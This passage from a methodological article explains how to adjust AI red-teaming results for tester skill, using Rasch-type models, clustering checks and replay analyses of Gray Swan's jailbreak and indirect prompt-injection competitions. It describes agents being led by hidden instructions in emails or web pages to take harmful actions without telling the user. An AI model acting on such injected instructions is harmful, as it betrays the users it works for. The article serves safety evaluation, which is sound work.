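| Testers only | No, because one set of tasks may be harder |

In the third row, the evaluator could still compare the models by assuming that the two teams are equally skilled on average, which is reasonable only if both teams are random samples from the same population.

Several shared models are better than one, because they allow the evaluator to check the link. Suppose two campaigns use the same tasks, and each sets its average tester's skill to zero. Both test the same three reference models:

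| Reference model | Resistance in first campaign | Resistance in second campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| R2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| R3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | −1.2 |

The first two changes suggest that the second team's skill was 0.5 higher. R3's resistance fell much further, perhaps because someone had published a way around its safeguards. If the evaluator leaves R3 out, a new model with a resistance of 1.4 in the second campaign has a resistance of 1.9 on the first campaign's scale. Using R3 as the only link would have given 2.6. Real estimates also contain random error, so comparing the changes can reveal a problem like R3's only if the standard error of each change is well below the 0.7 difference between R3's change and the others.

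### RedTeam Arena

RedTeam Arena is an open-source game from the group behind the Chatbot Arena rankings. In its first version, players try to get a model to say a forbidden phrase. Arena's *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform* treats each round as a one-on-one match between a player and a combination of model and phrase, and ranks players, models and phrases jointly.

The method extends the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from head-to-head results. In that model, the log-odds that one competitor beats another equal the difference between their strengths. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that this is the Rasch model with a second competitor in place of the exam question. Arena lets each side consist of several parts whose strengths add up. With the player on one side and the model and phrase on the other, the equation becomes:

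ln(p / (1 − p)) = player − model − phrase

This is the Rasch equation for red teaming. It is also an ordinary logistic regression, in which each round is a row of data with 1 in the player's column, −1 in the columns for the model and the phrase, and 0 in every other column.

Arena describes two ways to estimate the scores. The batch version uses all the rounds at once to find the scores that best predict the results, with a penalty on large scores. This penalty also sets the zero points for the scores.

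Leaving aside the penalty, the online version updates each score after every round by a fixed learning rate times the difference between the result and the prediction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a predicted 27% chance of success, a success raises the player's score by 0.1 × (1 − 0.27) = 0.073 and lowers the model's and phrase's scores by the same amount each. A failure moves each score the other way by 0.027. When 27% is the true chance, these changes cancel on average, but each round still moves the scores, so they never settle.

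Arena calls this both a benefit and a drawback, since online scores, unlike batch scores, can track players who improve. RedTeam Arena uses the online version, which suits a game. The batch version is usually better for a safety comparison because its result doesn't depend on the order of the rounds. The online version also moves all three scores by the same amount however well established they are, so an expert who has just joined will lower the score of a model that thousands of people have already attacked.

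Arena's description counts a round as a win if the player "won (or forfeited)". If the software does the same, giving up raises a player's leaderboard score and makes the model look weaker. Arena also says it normally multiplies its scores by 400 and adds 1,000 to resemble chess ratings. On that scale, a 400-point gap means odds of about 2.7 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 in chess.

### Estimating the ability of annotators

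Chess ratings, known as Elo ratings, come from the same kind of one-result-at-a-time updating. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, replace it with a fit to all the results at once and add a term for the people who supply them. These people are annotators, who vote on which of two models gave the better answer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = annotator's ability × (strength of first model − strength of second model)

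An annotator's ability multiplies the gap in strength between the two models. If it were added instead, it would cancel, because a lenient annotator is lenient to both answers. Ability is therefore a discrimination parameter attached to a person. If the first model is stronger by 1, an annotator with an ability of 2 prefers it 88% of the time. An annotator with an ability of 0 votes at random, and one with a negative ability tends to prefer the weaker model.

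If nothing fixes the scale, reversing the sign of every strength and every ability in the equation reverses the ranking without changing the predictions. When Liu and colleagues ran the method five times without a constraint, two runs appeared to give one order and three the reverse. They solved this by making the abilities add up to 1, which in effect assumes that most annotators vote sensibly.

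The researchers tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023. Keeping only annotators with at least 50 votes left 42 people, 20 models and 4,321 of the original 33,000 votes. Accounting for annotators' ability improved predictions only slightly, from 0.749 to 0.758 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method helped more in simulations where the researchers corrupted some annotators' votes. Its rankings changed only about 30% as much as those from the older methods, and it gave nearly all the corrupted annotators negative ability scores.

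This approach could suit side-by-side tests like OpenAI's, in which testers say which of two answers is less safe. But it would measure how reliably testers judge answers, not how well they attack. It also rewards agreement with the overall ranking, so a chemist who spots dangerous details that everyone else misses could get a low score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of ability is simplistic.

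### Safety benchmarks without testers

Several 2026 papers apply item response theory to AI safety without human testers, treating the AI model as the pupil and a fixed prompt as the exam question. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted two-parameter models to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) did the same for six benchmarks.

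When two evaluations don't use testers, shared prompts are enough to link them. Models can even answer different prompts and still get scores on a common scale, if researchers have already estimated the prompts' difficulty and discrimination.

The papers also show that such a scale can separate models with similar raw scores. On one set of 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but Spagliardi and colleagues estimated abilities ranging from 1.19 to 6.06 for those 67. The highest estimates are less certain than they look because they depend on very few unsafe responses. A score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe responses, while a score of 99.9% means only one.

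Those prompts came from Anthropic's human red teaming in 2022. Their writers' skill is now a fixed part of each prompt's difficulty, and the scores have the same limits as those from any other replay of old attacks.

Evaluators of human testers can still borrow the method for choosing prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts, each chosen in light of a model's previous responses, could replace several benchmarks and cut their cost by 97% to 99%. The saving comes from avoiding prompts whose outcome is nearly certain. If p is the chance of success, an attempt's information about skill is proportional to p(1 − p), so an attempt with a 50% chance gives about as much information as five attempts with a 5% chance. Evaluators should therefore give testers tasks they solve about half the time.

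Other researchers have placed people and AI models on one scale to compare how well they answer questions. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, estimated the skill of 172 people and ten language models together on a new set of trick questions, but nobody in that study attacked a model.

### The capability gap between AI attackers and their targets

The most direct evidence that success depends on skill minus resistance comes from AI attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 language models and had them attack other models. The current version of the study covers over 600 attacker-target pairs, 29 targets and four attack methods. The first version, titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered over 500 pairs and two methods.

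The researchers did not estimate skill and resistance from the attacks themselves. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds of a correct answer minus the target's. The typical relationship was:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Here p is the share of 50 harmful requests that succeeded at least once in up to 25 tries, using the best attack method for that pair. p follows an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, when plotted against the gap. An attacker one unit more capable than its target succeeds on 72% of requests, an equal attacker on 31%, and an attacker one unit less capable on 7%.

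This supports the Rasch form less directly than it appears to. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each target, and a target's own MMLU-Pro score is constant, so subtracting it moves the curve sideways without improving the fit. Each curve therefore shows that success rises with the attacker's capability, but not that the target's capability offsets it. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family of targets also closely matched the results for leading closed models that the researchers had not used to fit it, which is better evidence for subtraction.

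Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their MMLU-Pro scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the typical relationship. An item response model would have handled them more easily, because it estimates resistance from the attack results and would have given them high values. However, stronger attack methods also made the curve steeper, which the two-parameter model allows but the basic Rasch model does not.

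Panfilov and colleagues forecast human success without human participants, by assuming that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Their equation gives a success rate of 31% against a target with the same score, 11% against one that scores 95% and 5% against one that scores 97%. Near the maximum score, a few errors in the answer key could noticeably change the forecast. More importantly, nobody has shown that a person's score on such a test predicts skill at red teaming. The researchers found that attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with those in science and mathematics, and they suggest that persuasion may matter. They also note that people keep learning and can apply a discovery from one harmful request to the next.

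It is also harder to test whether effects add together for human testers than for AI models. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that researchers can ask an AI model the same question many times, measure its chance of success directly, and check whether skill and difficulty combine as the equation requires. People remember their earlier attempts, so giving a person the same task again doesn't measure the same chance of success.

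### Where one scale fails

A single skill figure is misleading if testers have several kinds of skill. One person may be good at persuasion and another at exploiting software, and each will find a different model weak. Benchmark studies have found the same problem with single scores for target models. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the responses of 81 models to 398 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They hid some responses and tried to predict them. The prediction error was 0.470 with one ability per model, 0.322 with a more flexible one-ability version, and 0.258 with three abilities, one for each of direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text.

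*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models. Success against GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5% but ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack. That range is consistent with the Rasch model, since some attacks may work better than others against every model. But the attacks that stood out against GPT-5.1 were different from those that stood out against GPT-OSS-120B, where success averaged only 9% but reached 82% for one attack. A single resistance figure for each model cannot reproduce that pattern. If the same is true of human testers, the evaluator should estimate resistance separately for each kind of attack, which requires several attempts of each kind from each tester.

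Tasks can also favour the testers of one model. Suppose the testers of model A are programmers and the testers of model B are nurses. A will look weak on hacking tasks and B on medical ones, even if the two groups are equally skilled overall and the models are equally strong. Specialists in educational testing call this differential item functioning. They look for it by comparing how people from different groups, but with similar overall ability, do on each question.

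Stewart and colleagues did this for 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and found prompts on which equally able models from the two companies scored differently. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the models on ability at the same kind of request. The prompts may therefore have seemed unfair because a single score combined several abilities, although real differences between the developers remain possible.

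Skill growth also undermines any link that relies on returning testers. The evaluator can let each tester's estimated skill change over time, much as Mignemi and colleagues do for the severity of judges, while holding the resistance of an unchanged reference model constant.

Sparse data may be the most common obstacle. In the example at the start, the two testers' skills were 1 and −1, a large difference. If each makes 20 attempts against the model with a resistance of 2, the weaker tester will succeed about once, and the standard errors are roughly 0.5 for the stronger tester and 1.05 for the weaker one. The estimated difference of 2 has a standard error of about 1.2, so the evaluator couldn't be confident that the testers differ at all. Against a model with a resistance of 0, the same 40 attempts would give a standard error of about 0.7, which is small enough to tell the testers apart.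 Evaluators should therefore measure testers on a fairly weak model before they attack a strong one.

Estimating discrimination requires even more data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves, picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated their discrimination in the other half. On one benchmark, the prompts kept only 28% of their original discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that discouraged extreme values raised this to 68%. Few red-teaming exercises have as many testers as that study had models, so estimates of each model's discrimination made without such assumptions will mostly reflect noise.

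### When it is worth the trouble

When the same people try the same tasks on every model in a single campaign, the Rasch model gives the same comparison as ordinary logistic regression, because it is the same equation. The evaluator gains only a more convenient way to describe the results.

Item response models become more useful when an organisation tests new AI models every few months with changing testers and tasks. It can keep a bank of tasks of known difficulty, measure new testers on a few of them, and use frozen reference models to put each campaign on the original scale. It can also identify testers with unlikely patterns of results. Someone who fails the easy tasks but solves the hard ones may have borrowed another person's attack. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the same idea to detect models that they had told to be unusually cautious on only some prompts, and caught at least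 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the normal models.

The two-parameter version is worth trying when the evaluator has many testers with a wide range of skill and needs to know whether a model is weak against everyone or only against experts. With 20 testers and two models, reporting separate success rates for experts and novices would be more informative.

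## Checking the adjustment and reporting it

An adjusted comparison can still depend on one unusual tester or on a false assumption about all the testers. The evaluator can find many of these problems with a few checks, the first of which need only a spreadsheet.

### Who tested what

The evaluator should first tabulate each tester's attempts and successes on each model. In this invented example, eleven testers attacked models A and B, and each tester made the same number of attempts on each model.

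| Testers | Attempts on each model | Successes on A | Successes on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 56 (28%) |
| Ten others, with 20 attempts each per model | 200 | 20 (10%) | 24 (12%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 40 (10%) | 80 (20%) |

General skill cannot explain the 10-point gap, because everyone split their attempts equally between the two models. But one person made half of the 800 attempts, so they can't all be treated as independent. If they were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 2.5 points and B would clearly be weaker.

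Economists call a group of related observations, such as one tester's attempts, a cluster. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide to analysing such data, recommends always reporting the number of clusters and their median and maximum size. Here there are 11 testers, with a median of 40 attempts and a maximum of 400. It also describes an effective number of clusters, which falls when a few clusters are much larger than the rest. In this simple case it is one divided by the sum of the testers' squared shares of attempts, 1 / (0.5² + 10 × 0.05²), or about 3.6.

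No number of testers is automatically enough. MacKinnon and colleagues report that standard methods can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters and unreliable with 200. In one simulation, half of the data came from a single cluster, as in the example. With 201 clusters, a common test that should raise false alarms 5% of the time did so almost 50% of the time.

### Leaving testers out

Next, the evaluator should repeat the analysis without the most prolific tester and then without the most successful one. Removing Tester 1, the most prolific, shrinks the gap from 10 points to 2. The most successful tester, one of the other ten, succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts, and removing that person hardly changes the gap. B's apparent weakness therefore comes mainly from Tester 1.

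Leaving out each tester in turn also gives a standard error, called the jackknife:

standard error = √[(G − 1) / G × sum of (estimate without one tester − full estimate)²]

G is the number of testers. Suppose that, of the ten less active testers, six had one more success on B than on A, two had one fewer, one had two more, and one had two fewer. The jackknife standard error is then 7.8 points, three times the original figure, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −7 to 27 points.

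Even that interval may be too narrow when one person dominates the data. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) cites simulations based on 1,309 regressions from 30 published papers, in which results were much less reliable when one or two clusters had an outsized influence. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026), which tested ways of estimating the effects of policy changes, found that the jackknife was much better than two common alternatives but still produced too many false alarms when a policy affected only a few clusters. In a nested design, the equivalent is a model that only a few testers attacked.

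Sometimes removing one tester makes the comparison impossible, for example because nobody else attacked both models. In that case, MacKinnon and colleagues advise that the original estimate should probably not be believed.

Tester 1's successes were real, so the 2-point gap should not simply replace the 10-point one. If the goal is to estimate the average tester's success rate, each person should count equally, which gives a gap of 3.5 points. The evaluator should also report that one person found B much easier to break.

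A similar check works for individual judgments. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes with the most influence on several public rankings, removed them and recalculated the scores. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, the model that moved up to first place had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Changing the top model on MT-bench, which used expert judges and carefully designed questions, took the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes. Because the search looks for the worst case, a reversal after two votes shows that the top two models were nearly tied but doesn't prove that the original order was wrong.

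### Predicting the missing tester

The evaluator can also fit the regression without one person and see how well it predicts that person's results. In the example, the other ten testers did only slightly better on B than on A. A regression fitted to their results predicts that Tester 1, who had 20 successes on A, would have about 24 on B, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 50. Tester 1 had 56, so the regression doesn't describe Tester 1 well.

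The evaluator should leave out whole testers rather than scattered attempts, because a regression fitted to half of Tester 1's attempts can easily predict the other half without showing how well it would predict a new person's results. Luettgau and colleagues compare regressions using WAIC, a measure of how accurately each would predict new data. WAIC has the same limitation if the evaluator calculates it attempt by attempt.

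With a random-effects regression, the evaluator can also calculate a range that should contain 90% of new testers' results, then count how many of the omitted testers fall inside their own range. Eleven testers are too few to tell 90% from 80%, but if only half fell inside, the regression would clearly be wrong.

A poor prediction may be a sign of tester-model interaction. In log-odds, the gap between B and A is 1.25 for Tester 1 and 0.20 for the others combined. The difference of 1.05 has a standard error of about 0.43, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This conclusion holds only if the evaluator singled out Tester 1 for making so many attempts. Among eleven people, somebody will usually have an unusual gap by luck, so choosing the tester with the largest gap would exaggerate the evidence.

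With more data, the evaluator can let the gap vary by tester and check whether that improves predictions for testers left out of the fit. If it does not, there may be too little data to detect the variation. For one of the less active testers, the gap has a standard error of about 1.0, which could hide an interaction as large as Tester 1's.

### Resampling whole testers

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the original data with replacement and recalculating the result each time. The evaluator should draw eleven testers at a time and include every attempt by each tester drawn, because drawing individual attempts would reproduce the misleading standard error of 2.5 points.

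In the example, 35% of these samples leave out Tester 1, and their gaps are mostly around 2 points. Another 39% include Tester 1 once, with gaps around 10 points, and 19% include Tester 1 twice, with gaps around 13. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that a bootstrap distribution with several peaks like this is probably a poor guide to the true uncertainty. They also have reservations about using the method for regressions on log-odds, because researchers know little about how well it works there with few clusters.

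Another way to test the gap doesn't require resampling. If neither model were weaker on average, each tester's advantage would be as likely to favour A as B. With eleven testers, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to assign those directions, and 476 of them (23%) give an overall gap of at least 10 points in either direction. The evidence that B is weaker for testers in general is therefore poor.

Grouping can matter just as much in very large datasets. MacKinnon and colleagues studied the effect of the minimum wage on teenage employment using about 1.5 million survey responses. The probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance was below one in a million when they treated the responses as independent, but about 20% when they grouped them by state.

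### Testing the method on invented testers

With real data, nobody knows the true skills or the true gap between the models. The evaluator can therefore invent both and see whether the method recovers them:

1. Keep the real pattern of who made how many attempts on each model.
2. Give each tester an invented skill and choose a gap between the models.
3. Generate successes and failures at random from those values.
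4. Analyse the results exactly as planned for the real data.
5. Repeat about 1,000 times.

The estimates should average close to the chosen gap, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain it. Suppose the eleven testers succeed 15% of the time on average, the models are equally weak overall, and the true gap between models varies across testers with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. An analysis that treated attempts as independent would then find a significant difference in roughly a quarter of the datasets instead of 5%.

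The evaluator should also simulate less convenient conditions, such as strong testers choosing B or a few people knowing a technique that always works, because the method may work well only when the simulated testers satisfy its assumptions. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a complementary test that uses the real outcomes. The evaluator repeatedly assigns testers meaningless labels at random and checks how often the labels appear to affect success in the analysis. This should happen about 5% of the time.

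Luettgau and colleagues recommend running a similar simulation before fitting a Bayesian regression, to check that its starting assumptions are plausible. For example, the simulation would show that a spread of 0.2 in log-odds is too narrow for testers' skill, because if the average tester succeeds 10% of the time, nearly all simulated testers will succeed between 7% and 14% of the time.

### How much hidden skill would close the gap?

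These checks cannot rule out every difference between testers, especially when different people attacked each model. A tipping-point calculation shows how large an unmeasured difference in skill would have to be to explain the whole result. Suppose one group of testers succeeded in 10% of attempts on A and a different group succeeded in 20% on B. In log-odds, the gap is:

ln(0.20 / 0.80) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) ≈ −1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81

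The gap between the models would therefore disappear if B's testers were 0.81 more skilled on average.

How likely this is depends on how the evaluator assigned the testers. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 1 and each model had 10 randomly assigned testers. The difference in average skill between the groups then has a standard deviation of √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45. An imbalance of 0.81 is about 1.8 times that, so chance alone would produce one at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 7% of the time. The probability changes quickly with the number of testers and the spread of their skill:

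| Testers per model | Skill spread of 0.5 | Skill spread of 1 | Skill spread of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 20% | 39% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 7% | 23% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The calculation assumes that skill follows a bell curve and that a group's overall success rate depends only on its average skill. The second assumption makes the 7% slightly too high, because the log-odds of a group's overall rate differ from the average of its members' log-odds. The calculation also leaves out luck in individual attempts, which has a larger effect. With 20 attempts per tester, skill and luck together would produce a gap of at least 0.81 between equally weak models about 13% of the time.

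Self-selected groups of testers could differ by much more. Suppose experts succeed 25% of the time and novices 5%, whichever model they attack. A group that is one-quarter experts succeeds 10% of the time, and one that is three-quarters experts succeeds 20% of the time. Experts could easily favour one model that strongly if it had a prize or a reputation attached. Recruiting more people reduces chance imbalances but not those caused by self-selection.

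### When only totals are available

Many published results give only each model's attempts and successes. A reader can still do the tipping-point calculation and judge whether the required difference in skill is plausible. Rates of 1% and 50% differ by 4.6 in log-odds, which is more than the gap of about 4.2 between the stronger and weaker players who tried the Hack The Box contest's final task. Skill alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but it could much more easily explain a gap of 0.81.

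If the publication also gives the number of testers, the reader can estimate how much too narrow the reported interval is. Suppose 10 testers made 20 attempts each on A, and 10 others did the same on B. If the attempts are independent, the 10-point gap between rates of 10% and 20% has a margin of error of about 7 points. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the margin grows to about 12 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The reader should try several values, because totals don't reveal the true correlation.

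The best remedy is to ask the evaluator for an anonymized table of results by tester. Without that table, a reader can conclude that model A's testers succeeded less often than model B's, but not that model A is safer.

### What adjustment cannot repair

Adjusting for skill cannot make a comparison between models valid if separate groups of testers chose their own models, or if one model's testers had easier tasks or different instructions.

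Evaluators can fix some errors later if they kept the transcripts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two automated judges that often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response, an error that was rare on other models. New judges could correct this by rereading the responses, but not from the verdicts alone. The researchers conclude that flawed comparisons are often infeasible to fix afterwards without very detailed logs, and they ran new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough.

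Adjustment also can't reveal failures that nobody looked for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a lack of identified risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. A regression can estimate how often an average tester would have succeeded at the tasks in the evaluation, but not at tasks that were left out.

### What to disclose

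Red teaming has no settled reporting standard. A 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues examined six well-known exercises and found that only half had published specific examples of harmful behaviour. The survey proposes questions for organisers to answer, including why they chose each tester, what incentives the testers had and what resources they could use.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed relevant standard. It has 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts, for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and it states that it is not sufficient for red teaming. Several criteria still apply, such as describing the human graders, stating how often they agreed and explaining how the people used for comparison were recruited.

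Feffer and colleagues (2026) recommend publishing the text of the instructions or, if that is unsafe, describing it along thirteen dimensions, such as its length, its definition of harm and the time limit. They call a success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable". That is reasonable for comparisons but too strong for someone who only wants to know whether a model can fail.

Publishing each tester's results creates a privacy risk, even without names. A transcript may contain personal details, and colleagues may recognise the one person who made 400 attempts. Evaluators should use random identifiers, ask for consent during recruitment and group rare backgrounds into broader categories. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports the distribution of its recruits' application scores, which is one way to describe them without identifying anyone. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive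 details to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and publishing that body's statement about them. The same arrangement could protect full testing logs.

| What to disclose | Why readers need it | How to protect testers |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, including entry requirements and pay | It determines which attackers the results describe | Give totals for broad skill levels |
| Assignment, including the order of models | Testers who choose their own models can distort the comparison | Describe the procedure without naming anyone |
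| Overlap, meaning how many testers attacked each pair of models | Shared testers help separate skill from model weakness | Publish counts only |
| Attempts per tester, including the median and maximum | A few people may dominate the result | Use random identifiers and round very large counts |
| Judging rules, agreement and error rates for each model | Judges' mistakes can create a false gap | Give judges random identifiers too |
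| Instructions, or a description of them | Different wording can change the success rate | Remove names and contact details |
| Raw and adjusted results, with the range after leaving out each tester | Readers can see how much depends on the adjustment and on one person | Don't say which tester produced which result |

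## Published comparisons and how far they can be trusted

Four published evaluations show how much testers can matter. The security company Gray Swan ran two of them as public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent challenge from spring 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) describes a later prompt-injection competition. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues) reports a 2024 comparison of human and automated attackers by the data company Scale AI. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, describes a US government test from January 2025.

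| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A model or defence that standard attacks rarely beat is hard to break | Shown wrong by the Scale AI and CAISI tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest of 13 models in the prompt-injection competition | In doubt |
| OpenAI's o3 was the sixth most resistant of 22 models in the agent challenge | In doubt |
| People are better attackers than programs | In doubt |
| Claude models were much harder to break than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the prompt-injection competition | Upheld |
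| Attackers can break every model in both competitions | Upheld |

### The prompt-injection competition

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In most of the competition's scenarios, a participant succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

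Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. Their attacks succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 chats, excluding exact duplicates. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper concludes that such differences reflect the models rather than uneven attention from attackers.

Each chat was one try at one scenario. After reading the agent's response, participants decided whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attacks. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions. The rate per chat is the safer basis for comparing models. If participants submitted only their most promising attacks on one model and nearly everything on another, the first model would have the higher success rate per submission even if both were equally weak.

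The gap between models also depends on the definition of success. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of chats, and roughly half of those attacks also met the other criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 2% of chats, and only a quarter of those attacks met the other criteria. Counting the harmful action alone would shrink the gap from 17-fold to about eightfold, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would still look weaker.

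Gray Swan tried to keep participants from favouring particular models. It gave the models different random names for each participant, listed them alphabetically by those names and made the first one the default. But participants could switch models at any time and saw each response immediately, so they could work out which model was easiest and stay with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 chats and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000.

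The tests also differed somewhat between models. Three models could not process images and were tested on 29 scenarios instead of 37. GPT-5.1 was included in only the second of the two main rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others reasoned before answering, while Gray Swan switched reasoning off for the rest.

### Why head counts do not settle skill

The paper defends its ranking by noting that most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and that success rates were not clearly correlated with that number. This is weak evidence that attackers were equally skilled across models. The number of attackers barely varied, so it could not have explained much of the difference in success rates. With only 13 models, a correlation would also have to be stronger than about 0.55 to reach statistical significance.

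Head counts also give the same weight to a participant who sent one message and one who sent thousands. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of all activity, or roughly 4,800 chats each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414. The paper warns that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

Suppose two equally weak models each have 150 attackers. The most active participants succeed in 5% of chats and everyone else in 1%. If the active group accounts for 95% of the chats with the first model and 60% of those with the second, the success rates will be 4.8% and 3.4%. The first model will look weaker because the active group produced a larger share of its chats, even though both models had the same number of attackers.

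The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.9 in log-odds. For attacker skill to explain all of it, Gemini's attackers would need to have had about 18 times the odds of success of Opus's attackers against the same model. Individuals can differ that much, but two groups would do so only if nearly all the experts had attacked one model and nearly all the novices the other, which the random names make unlikely. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) is only 0.27, which a modest difference in skill could produce.

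A few people's discoveries also account for many of the successes. In a sample of 2,679 successes, the researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of the families each came from a single person. The largest family had 63 attacks covering 21 scenarios and nine models. Because Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, each small variation could count as another success. Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models began to accumulate faster between the 4,000th and 9,000th chat. The researchers suggest that participants may have found effective methods then and started reusing them.

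### Replaying the attacks on every model

The best evidence for the ranking comes from replay, which takes the testers out of the comparison. The researchers reran the 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, on all 13 models and two others. If a model could not process images, they left out the attacks that required it to.

| Attacks found on | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
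|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Attacks found on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the reverse. This pattern is especially convincing because the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked about as well on other models, even though replay tends to make the model that the attacks came from look weaker than it is.

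Tester skill could explain the first row of the table if only the most skilled participants could beat Opus and their attacks would work on anything. It would not explain why attacks found on Qwen failed against Opus. Many of those attacks probably came from the same busy participants, for whom a simple attack on Qwen was enough, which is itself a sign that Qwen was weaker.

The overall replay rates are less informative than the rows of the table, because most of the attacks came from weak models. Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed 344 and Claude Opus 4.5 only 44. The researchers also replayed attacks on the models they came from, but excluding those replays would make little difference. If half of them succeeded, excluding them would lower Opus's replay rate from 2.5% to about 1.7% and Gemini's from 45% to about 44%.

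Replay did change the order at the bottom, where Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) both did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini finished last in the competition in large part because of the scenarios in which agents operated a computer through its screen, where attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time. It may also have attracted better attackers, or more people repeating a method that worked. The competition is therefore evidence of a large difference between the Claude models and the weakest group, but not of the exact order within either group.

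This support is limited. With 44 attacks, each success rate in the first row has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, or more if several attacks came from one person. The researchers ran each attack only once per model. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, and the researchers acknowledge that this may make attacks seem to transfer more easily than they do.

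The other published account, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, describes the same asymmetry, but CAISI contributed to the analysis, so its account is not independent confirmation. Anthropic, whose models came out best, proposed the competition and commented on its design. Gray Swan has released the test environment and will run the full set of attacks on request, so outsiders can check at least part of the result.

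The competition's human attacks are already much less useful for testing newer models. When Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in *GPT-Red*, none worked. An automated attacker that could adapt to GPT-5.6 still succeeded in the same scenarios, though in less than 4% of attempts.

### The 2025 agent challenge

The earlier challenge was larger. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 anonymous models, with 44 harmful behaviours to aim for and $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it and ruled on appeals against the automated judges. Gray Swan (2025) published the counts for every model, and these five show the range:

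| Model | Successes | Chats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% |
| o3 | 349 | 13,958 | 2.50% |
| o1 | 2,073 | 80,895 | 2.56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |

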